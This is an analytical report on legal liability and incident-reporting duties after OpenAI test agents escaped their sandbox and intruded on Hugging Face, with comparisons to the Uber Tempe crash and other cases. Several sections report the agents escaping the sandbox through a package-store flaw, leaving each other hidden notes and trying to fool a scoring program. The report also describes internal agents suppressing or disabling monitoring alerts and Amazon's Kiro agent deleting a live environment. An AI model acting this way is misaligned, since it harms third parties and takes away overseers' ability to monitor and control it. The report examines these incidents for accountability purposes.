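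The state wants court orders to stop the practices and end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the practices and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000. But courts may also count misleading statements to individual consumers as violations. In a 2022 case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one.

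Hugging Face would receive none of the penalties. The Unfair Competition Law does not provide for damages, and it returns money only to people from whom a company improperly took it, which would not cover the victim of a break-in. To get damages, Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology said the nonprofit sued OpenAI on 29 September because Hugging Face was not taking action. The nonprofit seeks no damages, only an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, directly or through its agents.

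The nonprofit must prove more than negligence because it is suing under California's computer crime law, which covers knowing access. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the suit alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The main federal hacking statute also lets victims sue, and *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses whether a company could be liable under it when the intruder is an autonomous agent. A civil claimant would have the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor.

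The defendants in California's suit are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", which are placeholder names that California allows for defendants a claimant cannot yet identify. The state could later replace them with the names of employees, contractors or other companies, or it might never name any of them. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company, and pleads negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

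OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. That other labs have identified the same challenge bears on how hard the problem is, but *The T.J. Hooper* shows why this is not a complete defence, and it does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit, so OpenAI's formal answer is not due before mid-December.

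### Blaming the AI agent

California's Assembly Bill 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming its autonomy for the harm.

Legislators moved against the defence that an AI acted on its own before it had worked for anyone. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges that there were no examples of defendants using it successfully, and cites one failed attempt, by Air Canada. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, to buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada then refused the discount because its policy required customers to apply before flying. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy.

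In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The ruling did not depend on any employee having been careless with Moffatt's question. The tribunal deals with small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case was also easier than one about an intrusion, because Air Canada had deployed the chatbot to answer customers, whereas nobody wanted the agent in the invented case to intrude on the hosting firm.

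AB 316 still lets companies defend themselves with evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". The developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen that a two-year-old account still worked, or that the hosting firm should have closed it. The legislature spelled out these defences after business groups objected that courts might otherwise exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

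The banned defence may differ little in practice from the permitted ones. A developer cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent would do, and much of the same evidence could support either argument. The law may matter more when a jury divides the blame, because defendants often try to shift some of it to someone who is not in court. An agent is not a legal person or entity, so a developer should not be able to assign the agent 40% of the fault and pay only 60% of the damages.

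AB 316 also does not make anyone liable by itself. The hosting firm would still have to prove negligence or another wrong. The law might not apply to the state's suit, because it refers to harm to "the plaintiff", which fits a victim's claim better than an attorney general's.

### Dividing the loss between companies

Axios points out that an AI agent's developer, the cloud company that runs the model, the business that adapts it and the user who sets the task may all contribute to harm by the agent. In Australia, a user asked an agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user, the agent's developer and the company behind the booking system might all have contributed. A testing contractor can contribute too, as Irregular reportedly did in the Meta and Anthropic incidents.

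Suppose the developer in the invented case had hired a contractor to run its test. A jury might assign 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the contractor, and 20% to the hosting firm, because the firm could have closed the old account itself. The hosting firm's $2 million claim would then fall to $1.6 million.

For financial losses, California generally uses joint and several liability, which lets the claimant collect the full amount from any liable party. If the developer paid the whole $1.6 million, it could then seek $600,000 from the contractor. If the contractor were bankrupt, the developer would bear that share too. Some other states make each defendant pay only its own share, so there the hosting firm would get $1 million from the developer and lose the remaining $600,000. California's rule is better for these cases because the developer, unlike the victim, can check a contractor's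 finances before hiring it. The EU's new directive also makes companies jointly and severally liable when more than one is responsible for the same damage.

It may be impossible to tell whose agent did the damage. Two developers' agents might enter the same server with the same leaked password, and the server might have no record of which one deleted the database. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and a pellet hit him in the eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and since neither could, both were liable. A court could treat two careless developers the same way, but a developer could avoid liability if its logs showed that its agent had not deleted the database. The rule would not help the victim if only one developer had been careless.

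Companies can also agree in advance how to divide a loss. A developer's contract may require a business customer to cover claims about its agents, and a cloud company may cap its liability at one year's fees. These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them, so the hosting firm could still sue the developer for everything. The developer would then have to recover the money under its contract. If the contractor had promised to cover the loss but had only $250,000 in insurance and few other assets, the developer would probably pay most of it.

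## Which individuals end up answering?

A court can make a company pay without blaming anyone who works there. Prosecutors, regulators and employers can also act against individuals, who may lose a job or go to prison. When an automated system fails, the person nearest the machine is often the easiest to blame. Executives have been held responsible mainly when a law assigned them responsibility in advance or when they concealed something.

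### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car did.

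The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber's software never identified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

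The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, and they expected the driver to react during the delay. But the software gave no warning when the delay began. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and planned only a gentle slowdown, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. The car was travelling at 39 mph when Vasquez grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact.

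The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Managers seldom checked the video from inside the cars unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on using phones, and they retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

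Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision, and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (Insurance Journal, 2019).

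Prosecutors had already decided not to charge the company. The local county had once run a safety campaign with Uber, so Sheila Polk, another county's attorney, took the case to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation, Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her office did not explain why, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019). One reason may be that, under Arizona law, a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its directors or a senior manager took part in the conduct, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. A company can also be guilty of breaking a specific legal duty, but few such duties applied to testing self-driving cars.

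Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the show played on another phone. They also blamed Uber for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

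### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had limited control over it. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

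One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected, leaving confused pilots to fly the plane. In a passage quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Elish argues that the main causes were in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certificate covers. Nothing the autopilot did counted as a malfunction under its certification, so only the pilots could be found to have failed.

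Vasquez is only a partial example. She could have braked at any time, and her job was to be ready to do so. But Uber gave her a task that people do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down, and rarely checked on her. Holding her responsible for watching television is fair, but it is harder to defend the criminal courts dealing with her and not with anyone who had designed the job.

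*Unsafe at any AUC* gives a more recent example, in which a hospital makes a nurse responsible for checking a medical chatbot's advice, then blames the nurse for missing a dangerous recommendation. Engineers who approve agents' code are in a similar position if they have more changes to read than they can understand. The OpenAI staff on call on 27 June were in a similar position too, although they knew what the agents were doing and could have stopped the run.

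### How people divide the blame

Experiments give some idea of how jurors and managers might divide responsibility between a person and a machine. Early results conflicted. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites another team's study, in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

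More recently, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge employees who work alongside AI, in four experiments with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants (*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*). Each participant read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications, without learning which member was at fault, and then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants assigned the human employee 7 to about 14 points more when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, a small to fairly large difference (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations).

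This happened even when participants imagined being the employee. They thought the AI had less freedom to choose its actions, which accounted for about 5 of the 12 points in the experiment that measured this perception. The researchers did not preregister their plans, and participants could not assign any responsibility to the bank.

People blame the human less when they know the AI did most of the work. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a 2026 experiment, gave 300 people a story about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. From the low to the high version, the average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The level of AI involvement explained 39% of the variation in ratings of the human and 72% in ratings of the AI. The stories told participants how much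 authority the human had, which makes these results less surprising. They still suggest that an employee has a strong interest in keeping the agent's logs, since people tend to assume the human was in charge when they don't know who was.

Whom people hold responsible also depends on whether the company is one of the options. In the 2025 experiment *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, participants gave the company an average responsibility rating of 70, compared with 49 for the AI and 43 for the patients. They disagreed most about the AI, with many answers at 0, 50 and 100. An investigator who asks only whether the engineer or the agent was at fault may therefore get a different answer than if the employer were also an option.

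Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign blame when they learn that an AI cannot be legally at fault. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, one of which involved an AI system that deleted business data. About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told these participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the system.

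One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, and on the second try assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If a jury in the case of the deleted database used the second set of figures instead of the first, the hosting firm would recover $1.5 million of its $2 million loss instead of $1.8 million, because courts usually subtract the victim's share.

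In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's blame moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company. That figure overstates the problem, because removing one party and scaling up the rest raises every remaining party's share. After allowing for this, the researchers still found a shift towards the user or the victim in 27% of the answers. Real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other, so their verdicts could differ.

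Blaming the AI can also protect the people who built it or chose to use it. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, accept this but argue that such blame is still informative. The complaint "I don't know how it works" points to poor explanations, and "I couldn't change what it decided" points to a design that took control away from staff. Outrage that an AI system did something at all suggests that it crossed a moral line. This is a sensible way to begin an investigation, although Killoran and Park do not test whether it leads to the right cause.

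### Unauthorised changes and user errors

Companies often blame one person when an AI system causes trouble. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that someone had made to Grok's instructions without the usual review. Three months earlier, an xAI co-founder had blamed a recently hired employee for an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

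Both explanations may be true. But after the first incident xAI knew that one employee could change what Grok told millions of people, and in May someone did it again. xAI then promised round-the-clock monitoring and a review process that employees could not bypass, which suggests that it also saw a weakness in its controls. Neither employee seems to have given a public account, so outsiders cannot tell what they had been told or whether colleagues often skipped the review.

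In February 2026 the Financial Times published a second version of Amazon's case, reporting that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system the previous December. According to employees who spoke to the newspaper, the agent decided to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. One employee called the outages involving AI tools "entirely foreseeable".

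Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI error. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any software tool or with a person typing commands. It also stressed that the disruption affected a single service in one region.

The two accounts mostly agree on the facts but differ on which one to call the cause, and Amazon's choice is less useful for preventing a repeat. Someone at Amazon had set the permissions, and someone had decided that an agent could use them without a second person's approval. Amazon then required such approval for access to live systems. That is the right remedy, and it suggests that a careless engineer was not the only problem.

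A company can also attribute decisions to its human staff in general. Patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that an algorithm with a 90% error rate had denied care that doctors had approved. Killoran and Park report that UnitedHealth says the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. The court will need to know how often reviewers overruled the algorithm and what happened to them when they did.

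### When executives answer

US food and drug law has an unusually strict rule for executives. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rats in one of its warehouses and wrote to Park, who left the problem to subordinates. The inspectors later found more signs of rats. The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction in 1975, and he paid a fine of $250.

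Under the Park doctrine, prosecutors must show that an executive had the authority to prevent or correct an offence and failed to do so. They do not have to prove that the executive took part in the offence or knew about it. An executive who was powerless to prevent it has a defence. Penalties can be much heavier than the one Park received. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, though prosecutors had not shown that either executive knew the eggs were contaminated.

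The doctrine would apply to the head of research in the three-team case if a similar law covered AI tests. It does not apply to crimes that require intent, such as those under the main US hacking statute.

Delaware courts can hold a company's directors liable if they make no real effort to monitor its central risks, or if they consciously ignore warnings. OpenAI's main company is incorporated there. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let shareholders pursue such a claim against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. In 2023 a lower court extended this duty of oversight to officers, within the areas they manage.

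These claims usually fail because shareholders must prove that the board acted in bad faith, not merely that it was slow or mistaken. The duty is owed to the company, so any damages go to the company and not to the people it harmed. Executives who knowingly ignored a clear warning about model testing could face a claim, but Hugging Face would get nothing from it.

Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, was held responsible for concealing a data breach. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator, was investigating an earlier breach. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data, and Sullivan did not tell the regulator about the theft.

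A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the regulator's investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting what had happened and cooperating. Sullivan's supporters complained that others at Uber, including its chief executive, had known about the payment and faced no charges. That is a fair complaint about the prosecutors' choice, but Sullivan was not a crumple zone, because he had real power and used it to hide the theft.

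### The actions that name Sam Altman

Florida sued over ChatGPT six weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". It alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and personally chose which features went into production.

Florida has to make such specific allegations against Altman because running a company does not usually make someone liable for its wrongs. An executive who personally takes part in a wrong can be liable for it, even when acting for the company. The state therefore needs evidence of particular decisions that Altman made or approved, and it has not yet proved its claims.

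Sam Altman has a smaller part in the official response to the intrusion than the headlines suggest. In August, 15 state attorneys general (2026) addressed a letter to him as chief executive. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General published *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). But Alabama sent its formal demand for evidence to one of OpenAI's companies, for the attention of its general counsel, and none of the 16 requests mentions Altman. California's lawsuit does not name him as a defendant either.

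The requests could matter more to lower-level employees. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to identify every employee involved in the intrusion or the tests that led to it, and everyone who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. The second request has no date limit, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out.

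Investigators have good reason to want the names of employees who raised concerns. Those employees can say whom they told and how clearly, which could shift attention from the on-call staff to the executives. But OpenAI's lawyers would also learn from the list who is likely to testify against the company. Employees may find this especially worrying because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Alabama could have reduced the risk by first asking for the warnings with names removed, then interviewing the people whose warnings mattered.

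### Should a company name someone in advance?

Since 2016, British banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, so that regulators know who is in charge of each area before anything goes wrong. Regulators later extended the system to most other financial firms. If a firm breaks a rule, a regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Unlike the 2026 law that makes companies guilty of senior managers' crimes, these rules make managers answer for failures in their part of the business.

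In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He could be fined without having caused the fault himself, because he had not done enough to check that the supplier running the new system was ready.

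A similar rule would have established who at OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, which is one of the main open questions about the company. It could also have changed what happened before the restart, because an executive who knows that a regulator will ask about reasonable steps has a reason to find out why agents in separate sandboxes were leaving each other notes.

Naming one person as responsible for safety can create a scapegoat. A company may choose a head of safety who cannot delay a release, then dismiss that person after an accident while the executives who set the deadline keep their jobs. The head of safety may also demand paperwork that shows care was taken but makes nothing safer. These objections are serious when the named person has no power, but weaker if the company has to give the job to the executive who can stop a test, even when this postpones a product.

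The legal test also matters, because a manager who must take reasonable steps can defend an honest decision that turned out badly, while one who answers for every bad result depends on luck to avoid blame. Regulators should also be able to penalise the company, as they did with TSB, so that it gains little by letting one manager take the blame. Under these conditions, the case for naming an executive is stronger than the case against. If an AI developer has no named executive, the blame for an accident may well fall on whoever was on call.

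### Blameless review and just culture

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object was reclassified, and to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and limited its tests to 25 mph. Investigators would have had no reason to recommend any of these changes if they had looked no further than the safety driver watching a television show.

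Software companies use blameless reviews to find such causes. Staff write down what happened, what each person knew and why their actions made sense to them at the time. Managers agree not to punish people for honest mistakes, because engineers who expect punishment leave things out. Reviewers can still record that a particular engineer removed a filter, but they also have to ask why the engineer could do so alone and why nobody noticed.

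Airlines and hospitals often use a stricter version of the blameless approach called just culture, which separates honest error from recklessness. An employer supports someone who makes a slip, coaches someone who has drifted into a risky shortcut without seeing the danger, and disciplines someone who is reckless. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether another person with the same training would have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual will probably not prevent the next accident.

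By this test, OpenAI's on-call staff probably made an error of judgement on 27 June, since another responder could easily have given the same advice. Vasquez's conduct is harder to classify. Uber had caught many other drivers using phones, which suggests that the job encouraged it. Reading work messages would look like a risky shortcut, but watching television while in charge of a moving car is closer to recklessness.

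The same test should apply to executives, because a blameless review that doesn't examine their decisions protects them as effectively as a scapegoat does. If reviewers excuse an engineer's shortcut because of deadline pressure, they have to ask who set the deadline and what that person had been told.

A company can promise not to discipline staff who speak openly, but it cannot promise that they won't be prosecuted. Alabama has demanded all of OpenAI's documents about the intrusion, which could include a frank internal review unless legal privilege protects it. Aviation has partly solved this problem. US law keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages, and pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a confidential programme can usually avoid a penalty. The programme's protection does not cover crimes. An AI developer's employees have no comparable programme, so an engineer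 who wants to explain why the filter was off may need to see a lawyer first.

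## What must be reported, and when does the deadline start?

An AI developer can be required to report an incident even if none of its staff did anything wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all put this duty on the company, so an authority doesn't have to find a careless employee or prove that anyone intended harm. It does have to show that the kind of incident the law covers happened, and that the company found out about it and didn't report it in time, both of which can be hard to prove.

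In July 2026 Hugging Face, the victim, told the FBI about the intrusion before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states.

### The laws compared

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither applied to the intrusion.

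New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement comes from a 2026 New York State Assembly bill and borrows most of its definitions from California. The Illinois law is the General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from another in the Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems such as those that screen job applicants. The deadlines for general-purpose models are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that OpenAI signed in 2025.

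| Law | What counts as an incident | What starts the deadline | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of a model or loss of control that injures someone, harm on a catastrophic scale, or some kinds of deception by a model | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as California | Deciding that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
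| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | The state's emergency agency and its attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Becoming aware that the company's model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

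All three American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In that case the company must tell whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police.

The American laws give every company that trains a frontier model a duty to report, but an attorney general can seek penalties only from those with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied it, and the state would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, as Fortune (2026) reported.

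Legislators had considered stricter rules. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they tried to satisfy the bill's opponents by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

The first version of New York's law had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It also defined an incident more broadly. According to Mondaq's summary, a company would have had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this suggested the model could cause critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description well, but the version that takes effect in January omits it.

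### Did OpenAI have to report the intrusion?

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), if someone dies or is injured as a result.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. A developer's "loss of control of a frontier model", if someone dies or is injured as a result.
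4. A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring" that the company relies on. This counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law lists an autonomous cyberattack as one way this could happen, but the damage to Hugging Face was far smaller. Deception was therefore the only possible ground for a report.

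KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that SB 53 did not require a report, because the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". There is a reasonable case for this reading. The test measured how well the models could hack, and hacking out of the sandbox is the kind of behavior it was meant to measure. Companies might also run fewer tests like this if they had to report every dangerous result.

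But the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to defeat its controls. ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on particular programs, and the agents' instructions limited them to the specified flaw. Developers do run tests of deception, for example by giving a model the chance to switch off its own monitor and checking whether it lies about doing so. An exception for those tests makes sense, since a developer should not have to report behavior that its test was meant to produce. The legislature also told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes. And some of the notes that agents left each other in May came from training runs, which are not evaluations.

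The narrower reading of the exception fits the words better. OpenAI's stronger defence is that most of what the agents did was not deceptive. They reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the package store, which didn't require lying to anyone. The best evidence of deception is that most of the agents that joined the attack aimed to fool the scoring program. But a scoring program measures a model's results and does not restrain it, so a court might not count it as one of the company's "controls or monitoring". OpenAI therefore probably had no clear duty to report under SB 53, though not for the reason KQED gives.

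An OpenAI disclosure from early October fits the deception category better. According to California's lawsuit, Boone reports, OpenAI found agents in use inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were doing ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations would not help OpenAI. The state would still have to show deception and a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Xinhua reports that the lawsuit includes claims of public nuisance and breach of the Unfair Competition Law, but it doesn't report a claim of failure to report under SB 53.

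OpenAI may have reported the July intrusion to California anyway. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Outsiders cannot check whether those authorities included the Office of Emergency Services, because reports to it are exempt from California's public records law. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting on 1 January 2027.

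New York and Illinois would probably not have required a report even if their laws had been in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions as closely tracking those of the other two states, so a lawyer would have to answer the same questions about deception in less time.

New York's law also states that it does not stop a large developer from arguing that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, see this as a way to reduce the threat of liability for companies that report. It could encourage them to report early, before they know who was at fault. But "factor" is broad, and a developer might use it to blame its own model's autonomy, a defense California no longer allows.

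The European rules fit the intrusion best. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including cyberattacks. OpenAI would have difficulty deciding which model to report on. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. That exempts the research model that led the attack, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Reporting on Sol alone would have made little sense, because the agents worked together and a report under the Code should cover the whole chain of events that led to an incident.

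If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the five days ended on 25 July. The Commission could not have enforced the duty then. Its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### When has a company discovered an incident?

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, but does not define "discovering". The table shows when a report would have been due for each of four events, assuming all were reportable, which is doubtful for those before July. The late-May date is approximate because OpenAI has not given the exact day its team noticed the problem.

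| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Responders knew that agents were using the store as a message board and a route into the network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | Responders had found an administrator-level compromise | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
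| 20 July | Staff had connected their own tests to the attack on Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

A 72-hour deadline counted from 27 June would have expired a week before OpenAI restarted the tests. California's 15-day deadline, counted from the same date, would have expired on 12 July, when agents were already running commands on Hugging Face's servers. If the 15 days were counted from 5 July, the report would have been due a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out. Fifteen days is enough time to write a careful account of an incident that is over, but it is too long if the same agents are about to start work again.

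A prompt report might not have stopped the restart either. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a test. The report would have been more useful inside OpenAI, because whoever wrote it would have had to explain what the agents had done and why it mattered. To do that, they would probably have had to talk to the team that had seen agents on the internet in May.

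It is more natural to say that a company discovers an incident when it learns the facts than when it classifies them. Someone who finds water all over the kitchen floor has discovered a leak, even if they don't yet know which pipe has burst. OpenAI could argue that it discovered nothing reportable until someone recognised the events as a critical safety incident. But then the deadline might start only when a lawyer reached a conclusion, and a company could delay it by not asking a lawyer.

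New York and Illinois address this by starting the deadline when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This does not settle whose knowledge counts. In the three-team case, perhaps no single person had grounds for that belief, but the company would if a court combined what its teams knew. By 5 July at the latest, the facts known to separate teams at OpenAI were worrying when taken together.

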